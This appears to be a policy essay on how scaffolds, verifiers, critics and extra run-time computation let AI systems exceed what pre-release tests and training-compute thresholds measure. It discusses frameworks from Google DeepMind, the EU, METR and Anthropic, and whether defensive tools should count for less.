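In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to the alert level worked out above. The company set its alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. It planned to test models with suitable scaffolds, and to test more often or lower the alert thresholds if progress made the margin too small. A developer following this rule would need to forecast how much scaffolds would improve between tests.

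The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is the most explicit about safety margins. Companies that sign it agree to allow for improvements after the assessment and for evaluators' failure to bring out a model's full ability. They also agree to update their reports when new tools, more run-time computation or further training materially change what a model can do. These terms would cover a powerful new critic, but each company chooses the size of its margin and can respond to the critic only after noticing it.

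Regular reviews of a whole company can catch changes that tests of single models miss. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written after a pilot project, described periodic assessment of a company as much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. Such a review could cover the agents, critics and other systems the company has built around its models since the previous review.

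For misuse, a calendar is not enough, because a good scaffold can spread in days. A developer could also retest when:

- a new scaffold greatly improves a released model's score on a public benchmark
- a much better verifier appears for a dangerous subject
- prices fall so far that an attacker's budget buys many more attempts
- the developer gives the model new tools or prepares to publish its weights.

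Some of these tests would take few resources if the evaluators had kept the model's earlier attempts. The evaluators could run a new verifier on the stored laboratory plans and check how many of the plans it selected were sound, without generating any more. Testing a new critic would require new runs, because the model has to respond to the critic's comments.

A developer can also act on a forecast without waiting for a test. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress, provided the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed this threshold, which the review calls an early warning. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging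 Indicators* that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Waiting for benchmark results would have meant reacting after the research behind them was finished. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds, which affect test results only after someone has built them. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

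### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these difficulties will grow because more progress now comes from outside the base model. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they divide such "non-model gains" into three kinds:

- inference gain, from using more computation while the model runs
- systems gain, from additions such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use
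- asset gain, from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or restricted equipment.

Voting over forty answers produces an inference gain. A separate critic produces a systems gain and usually an inference gain, because it adds model calls. But if a developer trains its model on the critic's judgements before release, the improvement is in the weights, and an ordinary pre-release test can detect it. Non-model gains are harder for developers to detect because other people can produce them after release.

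Inference gains also reduce the advantage of the best models. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that combines many lines of reasoning and let a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. An attacker blocked by a company's safeguards might therefore be able to use a freely available model with more computation instead. Goemans and colleagues also anticipate gains from robot bodies, from models that keep learning after release, and from interactions among many AI systems.

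It first proposes that evaluators ask what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of what the model can do. This solves the problem of a verifier without limits, because a developer can calculate the alert level for the best verifier that each kind of attacker has the resources to use. A model can then be below the threshold for a lone novice and above it for a state.

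Goemans and colleagues also want developers to keep watching for new techniques after releasing a model. A developer could follow code-sharing sites, research papers, social media and agent leaderboards, and retest its models when a new technique appears. This should catch published scaffolds but will miss those that attackers keep secret, so developers would also need reports of actual misuse.

Forecasting could help set the margin. Researchers can plot how a score rises with run-time computation and extend the curve, but a new kind of scaffold may not follow any earlier trend. Goemans and colleagues accept that safety decisions can't yet depend heavily on forecasts. They recommend research on the difference between what base models and enhanced systems can do, to give forecasters data to extrapolate from.

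The proposal to place duties on system builders would move part of the responsibility away from the model's developer. If a company builds a coding agent that is much more capable than the model inside it, that company is best placed to test the agent and add safeguards. Most products built on AI models, such as language-learning apps, don't extend what the models can do and wouldn't need these measures, but it is hard to identify the few that do. Duties on companies also wouldn't cover an anonymous person who publishes a scaffold for free.

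Cloud companies might notice unusual amounts of computation, although privacy law and commercial contracts would limit what they could inspect. An operation the size of OpenAI's 10,000 agents would stand out, but an attacker spending $100 on a task would look like any other customer.

The main objection is that the base model still determines most of what a system can do. Big Sleep, a Google system that combines a language model with a debugger and other tools, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security hole. It used a model at or near the frontier, as did many other striking examples. If scaffolds produce dangerous abilities only when the model is already strong, testing and protecting the strongest models would address most of the risk.

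Good evidence supports this objection. In Nous Research's mathematics system, the ordinary model did far worse than the specially trained one with the same scaffold. The filtering formula similarly implies that a scaffold matters most for models that already succeed fairly often. A verifier with a ratio of 9 raises a model's success rate from 1% to only 8%, but from 25% to 75%.

Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best base models. They want other measures to complement controls on models, not replace them. The formula also supports this reply. A free model that improves from 1% to 25% over two years would still be below a 50% threshold on its own, but well above it with the verifier.

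### Why training compute misses these gains

Some laws use the amount of computation spent on training to identify which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

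Adding a scaffold to a model does not change the number of operations used to train it. OpenAI's 2021 verifier took about 0.05% as much computation to train as the model it checked, yet it improved results at least as much as 26 times the training computation would have. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. With a similar verifier, the model would perform on some tasks like one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both legal thresholds, even though the verifier would add only about 0.05% to the total training computation.

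That gain was for an old model on easy problems, so it is an extreme example, but it clearly shows that training compute can understate a model's ability. A limit on training compute depends on a fairly steady relation between training and ability, and every method that improves a finished model weakens that relation. Adding run-time compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because a regulator can't know in advance how much each person will use.

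Lawmakers could still use training compute to decide which developers must run careful tests, and use the results to decide which safeguards are necessary. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can designate a model below the compute limit on other grounds, including its capabilities and the tools it can use. But the Commission first has to learn that a smaller model has become dangerous, which again depends on someone testing it with a good scaffold.

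### Should a scaffold that helps defenders count for less?

Unlike many other enhancements, oversight scaffolds are meant to catch mistakes and misconduct. A developer might argue that a critic should therefore count for less in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

The case for counting a critic's benefits to defenders when setting a risk threshold is strongest in computer security. Suppose a critic lets attackers find 40 exploitable holes a month instead of 20, but also lets defenders find and fix 60% of those 40 first. Attackers are left with 16, fewer than the original 20. A rule based only on what attackers could find would classify this critic as dangerous and might delay its release to defenders. Google built Big Sleep and used it defensively. If the purpose of a threshold is to limit harm, the argument goes, a developer should consider the effect on both attackers and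 defenders.

The opposing argument is that the critic works equally well for attackers who have it. If defenders in the example fix only 30% of the holes, attackers are left with 28, and the critic has made things worse. Attackers also build their own scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complicated system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. In biology, nobody can install a fix for human vulnerability to a disease, so a better critic of laboratory plans may give defenders little to offset the danger.

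Better judgment can also help the attacker directly. A novice who can't tell a sound laboratory plan from a flawed one is in the same position as the manager with the contract. A critic that explains the flaws would help either of them, even if it never improved the model's own answers.

A critic's value to defenders should probably affect the choice of safeguards but not the measurement of capability. Evaluators should count everything the critic adds when they test what an attacker could do, because a discount for its good uses would hide a real ability. The developer can then consider defenders when deciding who gets access. For example, it could give the critic to the maintainers of important software several weeks before anyone else and keep its filters in place for the public. Anthropic already plans to exempt trusted users from its filters. This approach works only while the developer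 controls access, so justifying the publication of a critic's weights would require evidence that defenders can act on its findings faster than attackers can.
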